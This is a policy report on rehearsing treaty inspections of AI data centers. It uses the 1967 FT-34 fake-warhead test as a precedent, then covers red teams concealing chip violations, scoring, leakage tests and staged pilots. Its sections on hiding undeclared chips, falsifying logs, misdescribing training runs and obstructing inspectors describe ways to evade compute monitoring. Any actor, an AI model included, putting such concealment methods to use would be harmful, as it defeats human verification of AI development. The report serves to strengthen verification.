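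## How should a host team try to hide violations in a rehearsal?

A rehearsal with a cooperative host can't show whether inspectors would detect a violation, because inspectors who approved everything would get a perfect score. The control team therefore needs to choose a violation and have a host red team, made up of the host's own staff, conceal it. These staff know the building and its routines, so they may find weaknesses that an outside planner would miss.

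### Fake bombs in 1967

The United States ran a test like this during the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes a program set up in 1963 to find out whether possible arms control measures would work in practice. In the program's last major test, FT-34, inspectors tried to confirm that the United States was destroying real nuclear weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), gives the results.

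From June to October 1967, 26 inspectors followed four batches of weapons through plants in Texas, Colorado, Kentucky and Tennessee. Each batch contained ten real weapons due for retirement and eight fakes. The inspectors worked in teams of two or four and had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to think it was fake. Specialists in classified information attended every inspection and recorded what the inspectors could have learned.

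| What inspectors could use | Fakes caught | Real weapons called fake | All calls correct | Classified items exposed | Value of the secrets (experts' scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A view of the outside, with weights and measurements | 3% | 15% | 49% | 34 | 9 |
| The above, plus open access doors and a Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 68% | 41 | 18 |
| The above, plus photographs and better radiation detectors | 53% | 8% | 75% | 60 | 27 |
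| The above, plus X-ray pictures | 62% | 5% | 81% | 112 | 97 |

With the least access, the teams scored slightly below the 56% they would have gotten by calling every weapon real. Even with X-rays, no team correctly identified all 18 weapons in a batch.

As detection improved, further gains exposed more classified items. Opening the access doors and allowing a Geiger counter raised the share of fakes caught by 37 percentage points and exposed seven more classified items. Adding X-rays raised the share by only nine points and exposed 52 more. Some items were exposed more than once. When each is counted only once, the total rises from 33 at the lowest level of access to 60 at the highest.

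Some secrets matter more than others, so anonymous weapons experts later scored how much each level of access would be worth to a foreign government. By their scores, X-rays more than tripled the value of what inspectors could learn. In a separate paper exercise, laboratory staff identified every weapon correctly when they had full details of its disassembly, a level of access the experts scored at 445.

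The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, was more worried about the cheaper inspection steps. Its staff memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) warned that even a Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information". An AI company and a team of inspectors could similarly disagree about how much a power reading reveals, so they should agree on how to score leaks before the first rehearsal.

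The inspectors did much worse in the laboratory, where they checked the uranium and plutonium from the weapons using the host's equipment. Plant staff secretly interfered with 187 of 504 operations, and the inspectors caught seven, or about 4%. They caught most of those seven because equipment failed or staff made mistakes. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 deceptions it faced.

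The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed a laboratory under their own control. The same reasoning supports joint control of the cluster that reruns a sample of a data center's work.

In FT-34, the organizers designed three kinds of fake to become recognizable at successive levels of access and a fourth to pass every check. They therefore expected teams to catch 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the fakes as access increased. If they had used only the fourth kind, they would have expected no detections. FT-34 therefore doesn't provide a general detection rate for fakes. The organizers also described their laboratory deceptions as "relatively unsophisticated".

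The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* says officials thought secure and verifiable dismantlement might be impossible with the methods they had tested, though possible solutions have emerged since. The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant could cut the number of classified items exposed at the lowest level from 34 to one, but inspectors there would still have had little reason to believe the weapons were real.

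### Setting up the red team

Suppose the organizers plan 40 runs at the invented facility. The control team prepares and shuffles 40 sealed envelopes, 20 with a card describing a violation and 20 with a blank card. Each description gives the violation's class and size, such as 14 racks. The control team opens one envelope before each run and tells only the red team what it contains.

The host team should hide violations that would defeat the purpose of the treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission staff had doubted the value of FT-34 partly because the American proposal only required each country to hand over an agreed amount of uranium and plutonium, whether or not it came from real bombs. A run at a data center should test for a violation such as a thousand missing chips, rather than a typing error in a genuine chip's register entry.

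The red team should be just as busy before a clean run as before one with violations. If its members worked late only when they had something to hide, inspectors could learn to treat tired staff as a sign of a violation. Most of the host's employees shouldn't know which kind of run it is.

Two members of the control team then photograph the hidden change, list the serial numbers or log entries involved, and give both sides a hash of this record. They should check the change again after the inspection, because a concealment can fail by itself. In one part of FT-34, the organizers planned 48 deceptions but counted only 47, because a piece of rigged equipment hadn't worked.

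The red team also needs limits on money, people and time, or the results won't show what resources it takes to cheat successfully. It might have six people, two weeks and $100,000 in half of the violation runs, and 20 people, three months and $1 million in the rest. If the extra resources made no difference, the inspectors' checks would look fairly robust, at least against this team.

The control team should also record how many people had to know about each violation, since any accomplice could become a whistleblower. After the technician's slip in FT-34, the organizers explained the test more fully to the laboratory staff, and nobody repeated the mistake. In a real violation, telling the staff more would increase the number of people who could report it.

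Inspectors should know that the host may be cheating, but not how many runs contain a violation or what kinds to expect. They should get no results until all the runs are over. In some FT-34 training sessions, inspectors and controllers were taught together, so the controllers couldn't discuss their questions about the fakes. The agency recommended training the two groups separately in future.

In a weapon inspection exercise with identical batches, one group of inspectors took an average of 26 minutes per weapon on its first batch and 16 on its second, partly because the inspectors recognized the shapes. At the data center, the control team should vary the violations and bring in new inspectors during the series of mock inspections.

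The red team must leave safety systems and real customers' work alone. After the rehearsal, the control team should use its record to remove every dummy and correct every false entry, so that none appears in a genuine audit.

### Five classes of violation

Baker groups the threats to a chip count by what happens to the chips. The host might leave them undeclared, divert them from a declared site, move them during an inspection or tamper with them. A test of the whole inspection also needs to include false records, false descriptions of the work and attempts to keep inspectors out.

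| Class | What the control team might specify | Checks under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | The building holds 14 racks that are not on the register | Building survey, power measurements |
| Altered inventory | The register lists 1,008 chips that are no longer there | Random choice of racks, chip identity tests |
| Misleading records | The log gives a false account of 1% of chip-hours | Compute accounting, hashed logs, staff interviews |
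| Misdescribed work | The host declares a training run as inference | Current probes, rerunning a sample of the work |
| Obstruction of access | The host gives a false reason for closing part of a hall | Time limits, rules on refusals, the lead inspector's judgment |

The Super Micro case is an alleged fraud of the second kind. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report thousands of alleged dummy servers. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment describes preparations for a US Commerce Department check in December 2025. The company told Fortune (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. If the allegations are true, people prepared fakes on a large scale without a government's help, so a state-backed red team should be able to attempt at least as much.

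When misleading records are used to hide a violation, the control team should set the violation's size in chip-hours rather than as a percentage, because a small percentage error can hide a large violation. FT-34's inspectors compared the weight of the weapons entering the plants with that of the material leaving. Their worst mismatch was 800 pounds, which was about 3% of a batch but almost as much as all the uranium and plutonium recovered from one.

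Obstruction should also occur in some clean runs. Otherwise, inspectors would learn to treat every difficult host as guilty, which would work in the rehearsal but fail in practice, where an honest company might close a room because its lawyers are nervous. The control team could decide separately whether the host obstructs and whether it has anything else to hide. When obstruction is the only violation, inspectors should get credit for correctly reporting the refusal, without having to guess what was in the room.

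### Scoring 40 runs

Both sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a detection. For the uranium tests, FT-34 gave inspectors credit only if they picked the right sample and correctly explained how the host had interfered with it. A data center rehearsal could be a little more lenient and require inspectors to identify the right class of violation and the right part of the site, with some evidence. An inspector who suspects the cooling plant when the violation is in the register would not get credit.

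Inspectors must also be free to report that they can't reach a conclusion. The control team should count these reports separately, because if they counted as detections, inspectors could score 100% by never approving anything.

Suppose the inspectors detect 18 of the 20 violations and raise false alarms in two of the 20 clean runs.

| Result | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected: 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
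| False alarms: 2 of 20 | 10% | 1–32% |

The inspectors might therefore miss anywhere from one violation in a hundred to almost one in three. If they detected the violation in 180 of 200 violation runs, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would narrow to about 85–94%. With only five violation runs, even detecting all five would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%.

Small tests are also poor at comparing procedures. Suppose a second set of rules led to 15 detections out of 20, compared with 18 out of 20 for the first. If the two were equally good and missed seven violations between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time.

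The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the control team drew each of the five classes four times, and the inspectors caught every violation except two cases of misdescribed work. Their rate for that class would be 50%, with an interval of 7–93%. A real host would choose the class that inspectors are worst at detecting rather than draw one at random, so the 50% would matter more than the overall 90%, even though it is so uncertain. The organizers should use their next runs to test that class.

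These intervals assume that the runs are independent, but they wouldn't be fully independent. FT-34's teams made 720 calls on only nine designs, and a team that misjudged a design once would probably misjudge it again. Forty runs with the same red team in the same building would have a similar problem, so the true uncertainty would be greater than these intervals suggest.

False alarms matter more in real inspections, where violations should be rarer than in the rehearsal. Suppose inspectors visited 400 real sites and 20 of them were cheating. At the rates in the table, the inspectors would raise 18 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be wrong. Because the false-alarm rate is uncertain, the number of false alarms could be anywhere from about five to 120.

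An alarm should therefore start an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious site or activity more closely. More intrusive checks could follow, and in extreme cases the host might have to switch off some or all of its chips. A rehearsal could include the first two steps and score the inspectors again afterwards. If asking the host for clarification resolved most false alarms without letting any real violations through, a 10% false-alarm rate would be quite tolerable. FT-34 had no such step, and its organizers suspected that some inspectors who called real weapons fake were guessing.

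### If the host saves its best ideas

A government that might want to cheat one day has good reason to keep its best method out of a rehearsal. Even an honest company might avoid revealing a weakness that a thief could exploit. A high detection rate would then show only that inspectors can catch the methods the red team was willing to try.

A low detection rate is more informative than a high one, because holding back ideas can only make a procedure look better than it is. FT-34's organizers knew of better laboratory deceptions than the ones they used, and the inspectors still missed 96% of those used. Governments should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to change the procedure. If the procedure passes, they should try harder to break it.

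The organizers can also hire independent red teams, perhaps one from the host's staff, one from a commercial security firm and one from a third country. They could pay each team a bonus for every violation the inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues want red teaming to happen before anyone mass-produces the equipment, and they suggest an international competition or tests by intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies probably have the best ideas for hiding violations, though they also have the strongest reasons to keep those ideas secret.

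Comparing the teams' plans would give a rough estimate of how many ways to cheat they had both missed. Suppose one team privately lists 12 ways, another lists ten, and eight appear on both lists. The first team thought of 80% of the second team's ideas. If its 12 ideas are also 80% of all the possible ideas, there are about 15 in total, of which the teams have found 14. If only two ideas appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 60, of which the teams would have found 20. Both estimates would be too low if the teams thought alike or held back the same ideas.

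### If the findings help cheats

A report explaining how the red team fooled the inspectors would be useful to anyone planning to do the same. The US government classified the FT-34 report as secret and put the details in separate volumes. Parts of the summary are still missing from the declassified version.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a procedure. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that did 90% of its red teaming on open designs, which were easier to study and whose makers were more willing to fix problems. Baker and colleagues think the best approach may be to publish some details of a verification system for outside testing and keep others confidential, so that a cheater has to worry about unknown checks.

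A rehearsal could follow the same approach with two reports. The public one would give the rules, the number of runs, the red team's budget, and the detection and false-alarm rates for each class. The sealed one would describe what the red team did and would go to a small group responsible for repairing the procedure. The organizers could release parts of it once a repair had passed a new test.

Between rival states, sealing the report is harder. If both governments can read it, both learn how to cheat, but if only the host can, the inspectors can't fix the weakness. One compromise would be to tell the inspectors which check failed and how large a violation it missed, while a few engineers from a third country read the full account and design the fix. They would be slower than a team that had all the information, and both governments would have to trust them. An independent statistician should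 also compare the sealed ground truth with the published rates, because a host that wants a weak procedure adopted would benefit from rates that make it look better than it is.

The public report should include bad results. If inspectors detected only 50% of misdescribed work, publishing that rate would reveal a weakness to cheats, but a government with capable engineers could probably find it without the report. If the rate were left out, other governments might sign a treaty without knowing that it depends on a check that works only half the time.

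## What would a full rehearsal look like, and what would it test?

Searches of news, research papers and company websites up to early December 2026 found no published account of a mock inspection of an AI data center, though a government or company may have held one in private. The closest published projects test monitoring equipment on real chips but don't involve a visiting team that has to negotiate for access.

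### The nearest steps so far

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute. The startup is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers that have 16 H100s in total and will run live workloads. The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team will choose its attacks without showing them to Lucid, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. Lucid plans to spend 18 months on the project and has not yet published results.

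Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster a state could leave undeclared under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Lucid aims to estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%. An error of 10% would be less than two chips on the testbed but 140 racks at the invented facility. The company acknowledges that the system is not good enough for a treaty and can't detect undeclared chips.

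Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a second pilot, which uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Amodo also grades progress across the field and, according to Lucid Computing, rates physical security and audits as not on track and red-teaming of recomputation as not started.

Others have called for more pilots, which Baker and colleagues suggest could come from voluntary company commitments or from work with government AI safety institutes. The AViD workshop in May 2026 brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers, and its organizers offered quick research grants, but *AViD Workshop 2026* says many of the approaches are not ready to deploy at scale. In September, Panda and McKeon proposed an "expert verification exchange". Both hardware projects lack people from rival countries who have argued over the same equipment,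 and such an exchange could supply them.

The latest official step concerns AI models rather than data centers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading US developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. These auditors may not count chips, but they will give companies practice answering an outsider's questions.

### Who takes part

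A full rehearsal at the invented facility might need about 80 people.

| Role | Players | What they know | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 40 site staff and government officials | The site, though only the red team knows of any hidden violation | Must offer another check when it refuses access |
| Inspectors | A leader, a deputy, ten pairs and two specialists in instruments and logs | The declaration | May not discuss their suspicions with the control team |
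| Control team | Eight people from neither side | Everything | Intervenes only for safety or to protect real secrets |
| Customers' representatives | Three people | How staff will handle their own company's work | May object to a method but not veto a check |
| Observers | Six people from other governments and companies | What the host lets them see | May not advise either team |

Each pair of inspectors would have one escort and one technician. This fixed ratio would avoid repeating the shortage of escorts in Norway and the crowding at Jülich.

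The choice of inspectors affects what the rehearsal can show. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Who Watches?* that near-term agreements put governments' oversight of AI labs first, while countries prepare for multilateral inspections. On that model, a national AI safety institute could inspect a domestic company in the early rehearsals. The host would worry less about its secrets, however, because its own government is less likely to pass them to a competitor.

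A country without leading AI companies could play the inspectors next. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would suit this role because it has no frontier lab to favor and no frontier program that could use a rival's secrets. It acknowledges that Beijing would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so a mixed team would be better. The article also calls for the Australian government to support voluntary pilots in working data centers, of which the country has 160.

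### Ten days at the invented facility

The host's preparations start two months before the visit, and the inspectors choose the date without telling it.

| Day | What happens | What the control team records |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before | Host submits the chip register, site map and hashed cable map, and starts sending hourly hashes of its job log. Staff fit the sealed probe boxes. | True state of the site |
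| 1 | Inspectors name the site at 8:00, and all moves of chips and cables stop. By 10:00, four inspectors are checking the seals between halls and watching the doors. | Anything the host changed in those two hours |
| 2 | The other inspectors arrive. They count racks while the leaders negotiate access. | Each request, the answer and the delay |
| 3–4 | Ten pairs open 272 racks, 68 in each hall. | Refusals, mistakes and interrupted jobs |
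| 5 | Inspectors trace cables, read the probes' results and ask staff to run test jobs. | Whether the instruments gave the right answer |
| 6 | Inspectors check log entries, have the trusted cluster rerun some jobs and interview staff. | False entries that inspectors examined but accepted |
| 7 | Host answers the remaining questions. | Which answers changed a finding |
| 8 | Both leaders sign a joint report. | Findings compared with the ground truth |
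| 9–10 | Both teams review the procedure. | Changes to try next time |

The advance team arrives within two hours because a host can change cables faster than anything else. The main team can arrive a day later because the advance team and the cameras make it difficult to remove racks unseen.

On day 2, the inspectors hand over a complete list of the kinds of access they want, without revealing which racks they will choose. The leaders have four hours to agree. Anything still in dispute goes onto a separate list so that the other inspectors can start work.

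The ten pairs can open 140 racks in a seven-hour day, so the hall visit takes two days. At ten minutes per cable, the pairs would then need about two and a half hours to trace 151 cables in one randomly chosen hall. On the same day, the inspectors collect the probes' results from the previous weeks and check that nobody has opened the boxes.

Day 7 prevents the common failure of ending a visit with a list of suspicions and no time to examine them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for an agreed procedure for escalating ambiguous findings. In the rehearsal, the host would first explain the finding, then offer another record or a closer look, and finally let a third-country inspector examine the disputed item alone. If the question were still open at the end of the day, the report would record it as open.

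The joint report would record whether the inspectors had confirmed each declared fact, contradicted it or failed to reach a conclusion. It would also list every refusal and how long it lasted. The host could add its own account but couldn't edit the inspectors' findings. At Jülich, the two teams disagreed about whether the inspectors had lost sight of a container. Requiring them to agree on one version would have hidden that disagreement, which was the most important fact of the exercise.

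During the review, the players discuss delays, unclear rules and safety problems. The control team still keeps the true state of the site secret until the last run in the series.

### What the organizers would measure

A full rehearsal would mainly test whether inspectors reach the right finding under different access rules. Under the tightest rule, they would stay in the aisles and receive only totals from the meters and logs. A middle rule would let them open randomly chosen racks and see sampled log entries. Under the loosest rule, the host would remove every cover and let them read the whole log on site.

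Comparing these rules takes many runs. Suppose one rule catches 90% of violations and another catches 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organizers would need about 32 violation runs under each rule. With three rules and an equal number of clean runs, the total would be 192 runs, which would take more than five years at ten days each.

The organizers should therefore compare the rules in half-day trials on a single row. They can measure how often inspectors recognize a dummy rack or a false log entry, then use the sampling formula to calculate the odds of detection for 1,400 racks. The full ten-day rehearsal might take place only three or four times. It would reveal problems that short trials can't, such as a negotiation that uses up the time for opening racks.

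The organizers would also measure whether the two sides can resolve refusals of access in time. The time available depends on the number of chips behind the closed door. If the chips run at H100 speed, the 720 in a locked cage of ten racks would need about 16 days to complete a training run at the draft treaty's threshold, while the 25,200 in a closed hall would need only 11 hours. A 24-hour limit for every dispute would therefore be stricter than necessary for the cage and much too slow for the hall. Inspectors would also have to watch the door in both cases, because five crews could remove the cage's ten racks in about four hours.

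The control team could test this by having a customer's representative object to opening a rack on day 3, or by having the host close a cage because of a supposed cooling leak. The clock would stop when the inspectors had other evidence that answered their question, even if the rack or cage stayed closed.

Operators will want to know whether their services keep running. If each of the 272 racks were out of service for two hours, the facility would lose about 39,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of its computing over the first eight days. If a technician accidentally crashed a job running on a full hall and it had to repeat an hour's work, the facility would lose another 25,200 chip-hours.

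The control team should record the cause of each interruption as it happens, because the total number would be a poor measure of the disruption caused by the inspection. At the rate of unexpected interruptions from all causes in Meta's Llama 3 paper, the facility would have about 380 in eight days without any inspectors, so ten more would be hard to notice. The team should also agree with the operator beforehand on a level of disruption at which the exercise stops.

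### A test for leaks

Daley notes that inspections in the test-ban talks created opportunities for espionage as well as assurance. Past exercises mostly checked whether inspectors followed the rules on phones and notepads. A leakage test would measure what someone could learn from an inspection even if everyone followed those rules.

Before the inspectors arrive, the host plants 20 harmless secrets. It chooses each at random from a list of ten possible answers. For example, it might put one of ten invented customer names under a covered label, write one of ten fake training settings on an office whiteboard, or load one of ten dummy models onto some chips. The timing of a series of jobs could stand for one of ten product launch dates.

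Most secrets should be able to leave the building by only one route, such as a photograph, a probe, a log entry or an inspector's memory. If someone recovers one, the organizers will know which protection failed. A few secrets should be recoverable only by combining several pieces of information, because a host can give away a secret through answers that are harmless individually.

After the visit, a separate team of AI engineers and intelligence analysts receives everything the inspectors took away, in stages. It gets the official report first, then the photographs, notes and instrument results, and finally questions the inspectors and observers about what they remember. At each stage, the team guesses all 20 secrets from the lists of possible answers. A comparison team makes the same guesses using only the host's declaration.

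A team that guessed would get about two right, and five or more only about 4% of the time, so a score of eight would be strong evidence of a leak. If the score rose from two to eight after the interviews, the problem would be what the inspectors remembered, and new limits on the instruments wouldn't fix it.

Honest inspectors won't try very hard to learn secrets, so this test could make a procedure look safer than it is. In half of the runs, the control team should secretly ask one inspector to spy, as a counterpart to the host's red team. That inspector should still obey the safety rules and leave real secrets alone. The control team could also supply a probe with a hidden recording function and see whether the host's engineers find it.

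Planted secrets are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Staff may guard them more carefully, and the host may not think of the detail that a competitor would value most. Better analysis could also extract more from the same material later. The organizers could keep a sealed copy of it and repeat the test each year with the newest AI models, which would show the host how long its data stays safe.

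### From an empty hall to a working one

Rehearsals should start where mistakes would do little harm, because a company would be reckless to let anyone first try these procedures in a data center full of customers' data.

| Stage | What it can test | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty hall with empty cabinets | Route, covers, photographs, negotiation, building survey | Different teams finish on time and get the same count |
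| Retired chips | Identity tests, dummy trays, moves, instruments, first leakage test | Inspectors reliably recognize dummies, and the leak team does no better than the comparison team |
| Live cluster of a few racks | Real refusals, job logs, customers' objections, disruption | Most disputes end in time, and disruption stays below the agreed level |
| Full facility | Four halls at once, large teams, the whole timetable | Results hold when new teams repeat the rehearsal |

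The first stage could be small. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a cage in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they learn. The cage has one cabinet, and the company does not guarantee any GPUs. This setup is enough to practice a physical audit, but not to measure a training run.

An empty hall would also be a good place to compare an in-person visit with an auditor-directed video walkthrough, in which a remote inspector tells someone on site where to point the camera. Avellar and Grunewald include this method among their checks on exported chips and see export enforcement as a chance to test tools for later AI agreements. The control team could build a false wall and see whether the remote inspector misses it more often than an in-person inspector with a tape measure does.

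Inspectors can't practice telling a real rack from a fake one with empty cabinets, which produce no heat, current or signed answers. The organizers therefore need to move on to retired chips, which solve this problem. Retired chips may also be adequate for early tests of network taps. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop whose participants thought small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could be fairly representative of treaty equipment.

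But a host with retired chips has no reason to refuse anything, because it has no customers to upset and loses no money when a job crashes. Only a live cluster can show how a company behaves when its lawyers are worried. Inspectors could usefully start there by testing the company's claim about which version of a model is running, because *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this check as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

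A failed leakage test should stop the move to a live cluster, even if the inspectors are catching every violation. The organizers can repeat a rehearsal if inspectors miss a dummy rack, but the company can't undo the leak of a real training method.

### Whether to start now

The political case for waiting is strong. The Center for American Progress (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Cankaya reports that China has essentially no research community working on treaty verification. A rehearsal between friendly countries would therefore leave out the distrust that makes the problem hard.

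*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts trial inspections last in a five-phase plan for an international AI agency, after shared standards and remote monitoring. It notes that the IAEA's members took 13 years after the agency's founding to agree on its model inspection rules. Rehearsing before the instruments are ready could also waste effort, because a new generation of racks might make the procedures obsolete. A company could use an easy rehearsal as publicity, or a government cite it as proof that a weak treaty was safe.

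These objections are much stronger against an expensive exercise at a full facility than against the early stages, because negotiating access, counting racks and protecting secrets don't depend on finished instruments. Engineers could also learn from early trials which instruments inspectors need most. Publishing the failures and the missed violations would make it harder to use a rehearsal as publicity.

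The 13-year delay is also a reason to start early. Baker and colleagues note that governments cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks. If an AI crisis had the same effect, governments would have to use whatever methods existed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says data center verification could be possible within a few years, but only with serious effort. Without that preparation, governments might have to fall back on shutting data centers down.

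It is less clear whether tested procedures would make leaders more willing to sign. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be more likely if the tools were closer to ready. Participants at Cankaya's workshop reached no consensus. Some expected verification to answer the main argument for racing, that the other side can't be trusted to stop. Others thought governments wanted faster AI for its own sake.

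Rivals have tested verification methods together before being bound by the rules. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 but hadn't ratified it, partly because they disagreed about verification. They ratified it in 1990, with new verification rules. Relations were already improving, so the experiment wasn't the only reason. But it let both governments argue from measurements instead of guesses, and a rehearsal with a few racks of retired chips could do the same for two countries.
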